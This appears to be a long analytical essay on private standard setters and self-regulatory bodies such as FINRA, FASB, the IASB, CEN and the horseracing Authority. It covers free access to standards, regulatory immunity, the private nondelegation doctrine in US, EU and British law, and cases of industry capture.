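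The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the foundation must be able to check the cigarettes against the ISO methods, and that access to the standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". But the foundation had obtained the standards, so it could not insist on a different test, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) and lawyers in Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* explain. The ISO methods still applied, although the campaigners considered them badly flawed.

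CEN and CENELEC (2026) again pointed out that the Court had not changed copyright protection. Clarke-Williams (2026) writes in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access, ECJ* that the European Union will have to bear the cost of access.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would require free access to standards through online collections (The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). A Commission official, Guillaume Roty, had told a hearing in March that the Court's rulings meant standards should be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC (2026)). The plan would cover about 3,650 of Europe's 27,000 standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*. The Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal.

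### The American copyright case

In 2013, the National Fire Protection Association, a society of heating and cooling engineers, and ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products, sued Public.Resource.Org. Public.Resource.Org had bought copies of their standards, scanned them and put them online for free. Federal or state law had incorporated many of these standards by reference.

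The district court ordered Public.Resource.Org to stop, but the court of appeals in Washington reversed that decision in 2018. It asked the district court to look more closely at fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2022 the district court found that Public.Resource.Org could post most of the 217 standards still in dispute, but not 32 of them, because those differed from the editions in the law.

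The court of appeals agreed in September 2023, holding that a non-profit group may post the full text of a standard that has become law so that people can read it for free. It did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when a law incorporates it. The standards bodies argued that free copies would destroy the sales that pay for their work. The court was not convinced, because Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for years and the bodies had not produced good figures for lost sales. They also kept publishing newer editions, which many professionals would still need to buy.

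The European judgment requires the Commission to provide the text, but people may still need permission to republish it. The American judgment protects a non-profit group that republishes the text, but does not require anyone to provide it.

The American ruling also left open whether a business can post standards. ASTM sued UpCodes, a commercial website that publishes building codes. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to block the site, and ASTM appealed. Standards bodies have also asked Congress for help. The Pro Codes Act would let them keep their copyright in a standard that has become law, if they let people read it online for free. In July 2024 a majority of the House voted for the bill, but it fell short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure.

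The standards bodies' worry about money is reasonable, because ASTM and the National Fire Protection Association get much of their income from selling standards. In Europe, CEN's national members sell the standards. If sales fell sharply, these bodies might charge experts more to take part, which would favour large companies, or depend more on industry donations.

Accounting standards are funded differently, mostly through the compulsory fee on listed companies. The fee covered $42.9 million of the $46.1 million that FASB spent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. FASB can therefore publish its standards online for free. This kind of fee needs an identifiable group of payers, so it would be harder to design one for a wiring code that millions of people use.

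### Why people cannot sue FINRA for damages

American courts give FINRA absolute immunity from damages when it acts as a regulator, because the SEC would otherwise have to do this work and people generally cannot sue the SEC for regulatory decisions. Judges also fear that brokers would use lawsuits to deter FINRA from disciplining them.

The immunity covers mistakes that cause harm. Between 2004 and 2005, a software error led NASD, FINRA's predecessor, to wrongly tell almost 1,900 people that they had failed the Series 7 exam, which brokers must pass. Some said they lost their jobs as a result. In 2008 the court of appeals in Washington held that the test-takers could not sue NASD, because testing brokers was part of its regulatory work.

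Immunity can also cover alleged dishonesty. When NASD asked its members to approve the merger that created FINRA, it offered each of them $35,000 and said tax rules did not allow it to pay more. One firm sued, alleging the statement about tax rules was untrue. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2011 that NASD was immune, so the courts never decided whether it had misled its members. The Takeover Panel has narrower protection, because British law lets people sue it for acts in bad faith.

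The immunity does not cover commercial activities. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Atlanta allowed an investor to sue NASD and its Nasdaq market over advertisements promoting WorldCom, which later collapsed. The court held that NASD was acting as a business, not as a regulator, when it advertised.

Appeals to the SEC and the courts are supposed to replace lawsuits. They work best for someone like Saad, who wants a court to lift a penalty. They are much less useful to people who have already lost money or a job, because the SEC can cancel FINRA's decision but cannot order FINRA to pay compensation. Legislators who grant a private body immunity could help these people by setting up a compensation fund or an ombudsman, but Congress has not done so for FINRA.

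### Withdrawing recognition

Section 19 also lets the SEC suspend or cancel a self-regulatory organisation's registration. The SEC used this power against the San Francisco Mining Exchange, a small market in cheap mining shares, because the exchange had failed to enforce the law against its own members. A court upheld the decision in 1967, and the exchange closed.

The SEC has never done this to FINRA or NASD, even when it found serious failings. In the 1990s investigators discovered that dealers on NASD's Nasdaq market had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, at investors' expense. The SEC found that NASD had not policed the dealers properly, and in 1996 it censured NASD and had it agree to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Closing NASD would have left thousands of brokers without a regulator.

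The SEC has not withdrawn its recognition of FASB since 1973. It has found it easier to replace a body's leaders than the body itself. In 2021, for example, it dismissed the chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors.

Congress came closer to abolishing that board in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have moved its work to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service says a similar Senate provision reportedly broke the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary matters out of such bills, and the final Act left it out. The board survived because of that rule rather than a favourable review of its performance.

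Regular reviews are one way to check a recognised body. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) must submit an assessment of its own performance to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) every five years, and FERC can order improvements or cancel its certification. NERC has kept its certification since 2006.

The best evidence of what happens when a government withdraws recognition from a large body comes from American higher education. Students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges that a recognised private accreditor has approved. The Department of Education reviews the accreditors at least every five years. One of them, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, had approved campuses of two large college chains, Corinthian and ITT, which collapsed in 2015 and 2016 amid accusations that they had misled students.

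The department withdrew the Council's recognition in December 2016. More than 200 colleges had to find another accreditor within 18 months or lose federal aid for their students. In March 2018 a judge ruled that officials had ignored relevant evidence, and a new Secretary of Education, Betsy DeVos, restored the recognition that year. The department, under another administration, withdrew it again in August 2022, almost six years after the first withdrawal. The colleges and their students bore much of the uncertainty during that time.

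A threat to withdraw recognition is more credible when another body can take over. The European proposal of October 2026 would allow the Commission to send some requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). It would also set binding deadlines and performance indicators for the work. The Commission could then reassign one urgent standard from a slow committee without ending its recognition of the whole organisation. New bodies would need their own safeguards. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small businesses.

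## What limits do constitutions place on handing rule-writing to private bodies?

Some of the firms that FINRA has punished argue that Congress had no right to give a private body such power. They rely on the private nondelegation doctrine, the American constitutional principle that limits giving government power to private parties. The Constitution does not mention private rule-writers, so judges derive the doctrine from the clauses that give legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, and partly from the guarantee of due process. The European Union's judges have set a similar limit, but in Britain, Parliament can give power to anyone it likes.

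### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress set up a scheme to stabilise the coal industry, which low prices were ruining. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners agreed on maximum working hours, those hours bound every mine in the scheme. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. A mine that stayed out paid a heavy tax on its coal.

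The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Justice Sutherland called it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the majority given this power were private businesses with their own interests, not officials. The owner of a large mine with modern machinery might agree to wages that would bankrupt a smaller rival.

Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers still wrote the first draft, proposing minimum prices, but a federal commission now decided whether to approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the Act in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission and did not make the law themselves.

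The modern test comes from these two cases. A private body may exercise public power only as the subordinate of an agency that supervises and controls it, as Judge Duncan explained in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026).

### Amtrak and the boundary of government

Amtrak, the American passenger railway, mostly runs its trains on track that freight companies own. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and a federal agency to jointly write punctuality standards. A freight company that delayed Amtrak's trains could face an investigation and have to pay damages. If the two could not agree on the standards, an arbitrator could decide.

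The freight companies sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. It held that Amtrak was a private company and that the agency could not overrule it. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government, so it did not settle how much power a private company may have.

The freight companies won again in 2016 for different reasons. The appeals court held that due process forbids a company with a commercial interest from regulating its competitors, even if the government owns the company. It also found that Congress had not provided for the arbitrator to be properly appointed. In 2018 the court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest of the law stand. Amtrak could still help write the standards but could no longer impose them over the agency's objection.

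The Supreme Court set out the test for whether a nominally private company is part of government in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a dispute over a political advertisement that Amtrak had refused to display. A company is part of government if a special law created it to achieve government aims and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors, even if the statute calls the company private.

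| Body | Who set it up | Who chooses its board | How courts have treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | Congress | Mostly the President, with the Senate's consent | Government |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Congress | The SEC | Government, by agreement of the parties |
| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | Private founders, in Delaware | Its own nominating committee | Private (Fifth Circuit, 2026) |
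| FINRA | The brokerage industry | Its members and its board | Private (district court, 2026) |

Once a court classes a body as part of government, other constitutional rules apply. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a Nevada accounting firm challenged the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct or failure, and the Supreme Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court ruled by five votes to four that this double protection was unconstitutional because it left the President unable to answer for the board's work. It removed the board members' protection but let the board continue, so the SEC could dismiss the chairman in 2021 without having to show cause.

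A statute that lets officials appoint a private body's directors gives those officials control over the body, but it may also make the body part of government, and its directors would then have to be appointed as the constitution requires. A legislature can keep the body private by leaving officials out of the appointments, but the agency must then control the body's decisions in some other way.

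### An administrator that does arithmetic

The Supreme Court returned to private delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* on June 27, 2025. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services in rural areas, schools and poor households. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter's rate using financial forecasts from a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company. A campaign group argued that this company was exercising Congress's power to tax.

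The Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Duncan lists what made the company subordinate: the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and could review its work afresh, and the company had to follow the FCC's directions and could not make policy. The Court said that an agency may ask private parties for recommendations as long as it "retains decision-making power".

Under the FCC's rules, the company's forecasts count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court accepted the system because the FCC could always revise the figures first. But it also described the company as "just doing arithmetic", a description that does not fit a body that decides how thin a wire may be or when a company may report a profit. The case clearly supports the use of private advisers, but it does not settle how closely an agency must supervise a private body that makes policy.

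### Horseshoes and the limits of oversight

The doctrine has faced its hardest test in horse racing. After several scandals over drugs and the deaths of horses, Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020. The Act recognised a private company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, as the body that writes and enforces national rules for thoroughbred racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

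The original Act required the FTC to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the Act and existing rules. When the Authority restricted the kinds of horseshoe allowed in races, objectors complained to the FTC, which replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Act because the FTC lacked that power.

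Congress amended the Act within weeks, giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, wording it copied from the law on the SEC and FINRA. Three appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, have since accepted the Authority's rule-making. The Authority still writes the first draft, which Duncan explained had never been the problem. The FTC can now reject a draft because it disagrees with the policy, and can delay a rule it has concerns about.

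The same courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can demand documents, search stables, impose fines and ask a court for an injunction. A separate private organisation does much of this work in doping cases. A person the Authority punishes can ask an administrative law judge within the FTC to consider the matter afresh, and can then ask the FTC itself to do the same, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

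The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in 2023, reasoning that the FTC could write rules to control their use, for example by banning unreasonable searches. The Eighth Circuit took a similar view in September 2024 and refused to suspend the Act. TDN's *Eighth Circuit Upholds Lower Court's Order Denying Horsemen's Request for HISA Injunction* quotes its finding that the challengers had "not established a fair chance of success". But the Fifth Circuit had struck down the enforcement powers in July 2024. The Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in October in *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024), with Justice Jackson dissenting.

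On June 30, 2025, three days after Consumers' Research, the Supreme Court set aside all three appeals courts' judgments and told them to reconsider. SCOTUSblog's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority* records the order in the Fifth Circuit case. Such an order does not mean the earlier judgments were wrong, and the two courts that have since ruled each reached the same result as before.

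The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again on December 17, 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous court that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). In its opinion, the court described the Act's amendment as the result of "a productive dialogue" between Congress and the courts.

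The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again on June 11, 2026. Duncan objected mainly that the FTC's review comes too late. In one case he described, a vet had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. By then the search, the charge and the hearing had taken place without the FTC's permission. The FTC may never examine a case if the accused person settles, and it has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction.

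Duncan compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines later. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. The comparison is persuasive for searches and lawsuits but less so for fines, because an agency can cancel a fine after a fresh hearing, so the private body's decision is not final.

The two courts apply the same constitutional test but disagree about whether the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before it searches or sues. The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC's new power is broad enough to allow such a rule, which would make it hard to say that the Act is invalid in every possible case. Duncan thinks such a rule would rewrite the Act, because Congress gave the power to search and sue to the Authority, not the FTC. Congress could settle the disagreement by adding a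 sentence to the Act that requires the FTC's consent to searches and suits.

Duncan also contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can investigate and sue brokers itself, take over enforcement from FINRA, remove FINRA's directors or end FINRA's recognition. But he expressly left open whether even FINRA's arrangement is constitutional. The FTC approves the Authority's budget under its own oversight rule, and it approved the 2026 budget by two votes to none. Duncan nevertheless accepted Texas's claim that the FTC has no such role. Approving the budget gives the FTC more influence than the opinion suggests, although it does not put the FTC in charge of searches.

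The Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling while the parties sought Supreme Court review, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Act therefore stayed in force in Texas and Mississippi, but other litigation has stopped its enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia. The Eighth Circuit had not issued its new decision by July 2026. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's response is dated August 28, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026).

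Other challenges target particular decisions. In April 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled for the racecourse company Churchill Downs, which had received a bill of about $2 million. FBT Gibbons reports that the judge found it arbitrary for the Authority to divide its costs using a formula based on each track's prize money. The Authority now charges by the number of horses that start. In October a trainer asked a Florida court to overturn his doping penalties, arguing that he was entitled to a jury trial and that a private regulator had exceeded its authority (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*).

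### Alpine's fight with FINRA

FINRA has faced a similar challenge since October 2022, when Alpine Securities and a related broker, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, sued it. FINRA later began fast-track proceedings to expel Alpine, which it accused of disobeying an order to stop misusing customers' money. Expulsion would have closed the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. According to Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, the court thought Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim and would suffer irreparable harm without this protection. A later SEC reversal would do little for a firm that had already lost its customers and staff.

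The ruling was narrow. The judges were unanimous about expulsion but split two to one over FINRA's wider powers, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The majority let FINRA continue its hearing and did not decide whether the Constitution's rules on appointing officials apply to FINRA. The court also did not decide whether lesser penalties must wait for SEC review. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, but the Court declined on June 2, 2025 (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)), and a refusal of this kind sets no precedent.

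Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the remaining lawsuit, Alpine's challenge to FINRA, on April 23, 2026. She held that the President does not have to appoint FINRA's leaders because FINRA is a private entity (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. In the eighth, Alpine argued that firms facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury, and she held that it must take that claim directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)).

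### Did the SEC have the power to recognise FASB?

FINRA's opponents say that Congress delegated too much power. In the case of FASB, the accounting standard setter, the accounting academic W. Dennis Huber argues that the SEC exceeded its powers when it recognised the body in 2003, because FASB did not meet the conditions Congress had set in section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The Act's wording partly supports him. Section 108 requires the body itself to be "organized as a private entity" with a board of trustees, but FASB is only a board within the Financial Accounting Foundation, and the trustees belong to the Foundation. FASB had also not yet received the statutory fee meant to fund it.

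The SEC answered the first point by assessing FASB and the Foundation together. This reading is reasonable because the Act requires trustees only "for administrative and operational purposes" and also allows an "equivalent body". Congress knew how FASB worked and was probably describing it. On funding, Huber's strict reading would mean no body could ever qualify, and a court would be unlikely to conclude that Congress created a power the SEC could never use.

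A challenge to the SEC's reasons for recognising FASB would be stronger than a challenge to its power to do so, because its policy statement offered little evidence that FASB met the conditions. A court could find the decision arbitrary even if the SEC had the power to make it. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* that the six-year limit for challenging a federal agency's decision starts when the decision harms the person suing. A recently listed company might therefore still be in time to sue, though it would first have to show that the policy statement was a decision that courts can review.

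Winning might not help such a company much. The SEC had used its older powers over accounts to recognise FASB for almost 30 years before section 108 existed, and it could adopt the same standards as its own rules.

The private nondelegation doctrine poses a more serious risk for FASB than Huber's argument does. A new FASB standard changes listed companies' obligations before the SEC has voted on it. In Consumers' Research, the Court stressed that nothing took effect without the FCC's consent, and the Fifth Circuit relied on the FTC's approval of each racing rule. The SEC can reply that it may overrule any standard or write its own, as it did on oil and gas in 1978, and that FASB does not punish anyone. No court has struck down FASB's role, and the reply may well be enough. But a legislature designing a new body has no reason to let its standards take effect before a government agency approves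 them.

### Meroni and the European limit

The European Court of Justice set its own limit in 1958. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal to subsidise more expensive imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, had left two Brussels bodies operating under Belgian private law to run the scheme. An Italian steel company, Meroni, challenged its bill.

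The Court annulled the demand. It held that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can supervise strictly against objective criteria. The institution cannot delegate wide discretion, because the recipient would then make policy in its place. It also cannot exempt delegated decisions from the rules that would bind the institution itself. The High Authority had to give reasons and face review by the Court, but the Brussels bodies had not been subject to the same requirements.

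The Court relaxed the doctrine in January 2014, when it upheld a European agency's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Britain had challenged the power, but the Court allowed it because legislation set detailed conditions for using it. The agency was a public body, so the case is weaker support for delegating power to a private one.

Meroni helps explain why the Commission adopts each international accounting standard separately, and why a harmonised technical standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The American cases lead to a similar design for different reasons. American judges protect the powers of Congress and the President, and sometimes a firm's right not to have a rival regulate it. The Court in Meroni wanted to preserve the balance of powers between the European institutions.

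### Why Britain has no such doctrine

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament may give rule-making power to a minister, a company or a club. For example, the Companies Act lets the Takeover Panel write binding rules without any agency's approval, which would invite a constitutional challenge in the United States. A court can formally declare that an Act breaches human rights, but the Act stays in force.

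Courts require a body using delegated power to stay within its statute, follow a fair procedure and avoid irrational decisions. The body usually cannot pass the power on without permission. In *Barnard v. National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal ruled that dockers' suspensions were invalid because a port manager had imposed them, when the law gave that job to the local dock board.

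Under this approach, a private regulator can fall outside judicial review, as a horse racing case shows. In 1989 the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa won the Oaks, a major British race, but the Jockey Club disqualified her after a drug test. The Aga Khan sought judicial review. The Court of Appeal refused it in 1992 because the Club, unlike the Takeover Panel in Datafin, was not part of any system of government regulation, and its power over owners came from their agreement to its rules. He could rely only on private law, such as a claim for breach of contract.

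Parliament can therefore create a strong private rule-maker quickly, but it must write the safeguards into the Act, because no court will require them.

### Drafting rules from the cases

An American statute is safest from constitutional challenge if a private rule cannot bind anyone until a public agency approves it. The agency must be able to reject the rule on policy grounds, not only for conflicting with the statute. Incorporating a fixed edition of a standard meets this condition because officials choose the text, but automatically adopting future editions does not. It is less certain that a rule can be treated as approved when the agency simply doesn't object, because the Supreme Court has accepted this kind of approval only for forecasts.

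The agency should also have power to amend the private body's rules. An amendment giving the FTC this power saved the racing Authority's rule-making in all three appeals courts. The power may not always be essential, since the energy regulator FERC instead rejects electricity standards and orders new drafts. But an agency that could neither amend a rule nor reject it on policy grounds would be as limited as the FTC was when it received complaints about horseshoes.

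If the private body can punish people, the agency should be able to review each penalty afresh, on both the facts and the law. Alpine suggests that a penalty that would close a business must wait until that review is over. These safeguards are not enough in the Fifth Circuit, so a cautious drafter would also require the agency's consent before the private body searches premises or sues. Congress could avoid this dispute by letting the private body write the rules and leaving enforcement to officials.

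None of this addresses the objection in Carter Coal that a business should not regulate its rivals. The racing Act survived that challenge because it bars people with a financial interest in racehorses from the Authority's board and from the independent seats on its committees. The challengers' only evidence of bias was the members' biographies, and the trial judge wanted proof of a conflicting interest.

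## How do interested parties capture a standard setter, and what prevents it?

Constitutional rules can stop a legislature from giving businesses power over their rivals, but a standard setter with a sound legal basis can still come to serve a few interested parties. They can fund its work, fill its seats, control the information it relies on or persuade politicians to threaten it. Companies that choose their own auditors or inspectors can also pick lenient ones. It is hard to prove that this influence changed a rule, because a company that lobbies for a rule may also be right about it.

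### Using a standard against a rival

Some of the strongest evidence comes from lawsuits. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most American states have made law. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 the leading maker of these devices, McDonnell & Miller, lost an important customer to a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, whose device cut off the fuel after a short delay.

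John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. The reply suggested that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

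In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, which forbids businesses to conspire against competition. ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it, but Hardin and James had used the authority of its name. The Court expected the threat of damages to make ASME watch its volunteers more closely. More simply, ASME could have barred members from answering questions that affect their employers and had several people review each answer.

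Companies can capture a standard setter's vote by recruiting voters. In 1980 a specialist panel of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) agreed that the National Electrical Code should allow plastic conduit, a type of tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the NFPA, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. An appeal to the NFPA's board failed because the steel companies had not broken the association's rules.

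Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, argued that its conduct counted as lobbying, which antitrust law protects, because so many governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), because the NFPA was a private body and many of its voters had a commercial interest in the result. Indian Head, the plastic conduit manufacturer, could recover damages for sales it lost when buyers and inspectors respected the code. The Court did not decide whether Indian Head could also recover losses caused by governments adopting the code.

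Official status does not necessarily exempt a rule-maker from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) that a board controlled by active members of a trade is immune only if the state actively supervises it. An official outside the trade must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. Courts apply a similar test under the private nondelegation doctrine.

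Antitrust law works best when a standard shuts out an identifiable rival, because the rival has a reason to sue and can prove its losses. If an entire industry agrees on a weak safety standard, there may be no injured competitor to sue. Congress also weakened the deterrent in 2004. Standards bodies that notify the government of their work are now generally liable only for the victim's actual losses instead of the usual triple damages, although the companies taking part do not get this protection.

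### Donations and levies

In 2001 fundraisers for the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) approached Enron, which considered pledging $500,000. Enron asked whether the money would give it special access to rule-making, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame*. The IASB's chief trustee, Paul Volcker, denied that the board ever received money from Enron. But corporate backers provided about $6 million of the board's budget that year, and the five largest audit firms had also pledged support, according to Accountancy Age's *IASB fails to name all donors*.

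Enron's question shows what a donor hoped to buy, but does not prove that donations changed any standard. Paul Boyle, then head of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) that the donations had led to accusations of buying influence. The IASB was replacing them with contributions from each country, roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. Britain's share was about £700,000, which the Council raised through a levy on listed companies. No British company paid more than about £2,000, so none could expect much influence.

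A levy makes a standard setter depend instead on the public authority that imposes or supports it. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* says that FASB's compulsory fee raises concerns about government influence over the board's funding and agenda.

### FASB's retreat on stock options

A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Technology companies paid their staff heavily in options during the 1990s and usually recorded no cost for them. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of the options and deduct it from profits. Opponents said that options used no cash, that their value was hard to estimate and that the rule would hurt young companies. The six largest accounting firms expressed concern in a joint letter.

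On May 3, 1994, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to keep the existing accounting treatment (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). Ten days later, FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford (1994), wrote that the board had been heartened by another resolution, in which senators opposed writing accounting rules through legislation. But Senator Joseph Lieberman had threatened to take away FASB's special role as the private rule-writer, according to The Register (2004).

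The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported FASB. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* recounts that he then advised FASB not to risk its future over stock options. FASB gave way, requiring companies to disclose the cost of options in a note but not to deduct it from profits. *CFO* magazine later reported that people involved in the decision regretted it.

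The accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 revived the issue. In April 2003 FASB voted unanimously to make companies deduct the cost of stock options, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Votes to Expense Stock Options* (2003). Members of Congress responded with a bill to bar the SEC from recognising such a rule until it had completed a three-year study. In July 2004 the House passed a different bill, which would have limited the deduction to options granted to a company's five top executives. Two Democratic and two Republican senators backed FASB that month, according to Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004). The House bill stalled in the Senate, and FASB issued its final rule in December 2004.

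The new rule could substantially reduce reported profits. InformationWeek's *Accounting Board Rules Companies Must Expense Options* gives the example of Apple, whose annual earnings would have fallen from 71 cents a share to 44 cents. By then about 850 companies had started deducting the cost of options or agreed to do so.

FASB's compulsory fee may have helped it hold firm the second time, but the fee could not have stopped Congress from passing a law. The scandals, the companies that had already changed their accounts and the support in the Senate probably mattered at least as much.

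### Accounting rules in the financial crisis

In 2008 banks had to report large losses as the market prices of their investments fell. American rules allowed banks, in rare circumstances, to move some investments into categories whose reported values did not follow market prices, but the international standard, IAS 39, did not. CFO quotes the European Commission's statement of October 7, 2008, which sought to avoid "any distortion of treatment" between American and European banks.

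The Commission prepared legislation to remove the restriction from the European version of IAS 39. Sir David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, described this to the House of Commons Treasury Committee as "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". The trustees suspended the IASB's normal procedure, and the IASB itself changed the rule on October 13. It considered holding an eight-day consultation but did not.

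Tweedie thought the Commission's alternative was worse. It would have let banks move investments at their original price without disclosing it, whereas the IASB required detailed disclosures. He told the committee that he had considered resigning but feared that another European exception would end American cooperation on common standards, according to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008). He also admitted that the hurried text contained a mistake about when the changes took effect, which he blamed on the lack of consultation.

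Until November 1, a bank could backdate its choice to as early as July 1, when it already knew which prices had fallen. *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2017) examines 302 international banks and finds that about 40 per cent used the option to reclassify. This raised their combined regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require against losses, by about €19.1 billion at the end of 2008. More than a third of those banks gained no capital, so some probably wanted to improve their reported earnings instead.

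The effect on those earnings could be large. In *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, Fiechter (2011) found that about a third of 219 European banks made extensive use of the option. These banks reclassified investments worth 3.9 per cent of their total assets on average, which raised their average return on shareholders' equity from minus 1.4 per cent to 1.3 per cent. *The IFRS Option to Reclassify Financial Assets out of Fair Value in 2008* adds that banks too important for governments to let fail made less use of the option to protect their capital. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that such banks faced less pressure from their supervisors.

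The change did little to rescue weak banks. According to *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, government support added €107.8 billion to the capital of the banks studied, over five times as much as the new option did. Shares in banks that announced they were using the option fell by about 1 per cent relative to their expected return, unless the banks also announced other support. Banks that relied on the option without raising real capital remained weaker in later years.

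FASB came under similar pressure at a hearing on March 12, 2009, when members of Congress told its chairman, Robert Herz, to relax its rules within weeks or face legislation. FASB published proposals a few days later, closed the consultation on April 1 and voted the next day. The changes gave companies more freedom to use their own estimates when markets were inactive, and let banks keep part of the losses on some debt investments out of their profits. One change passed by three votes to two. FASB was funded by a compulsory fee, but this did not protect it from the threat of legislation.

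Elected politicians have a legitimate interest in rules that affect the whole economy, so not every intervention is capture. Boyle compared accounting standards to interest rates, which many governments let an independent central bank set to meet a public goal. Under a similar arrangement for accounting standards, politicians would choose the goal and question the experts, but the experts would make the individual decisions. The IASB lacked the public standing of a central bank, and in 2009 it gained a monitoring board of public authorities that approves its trustees.

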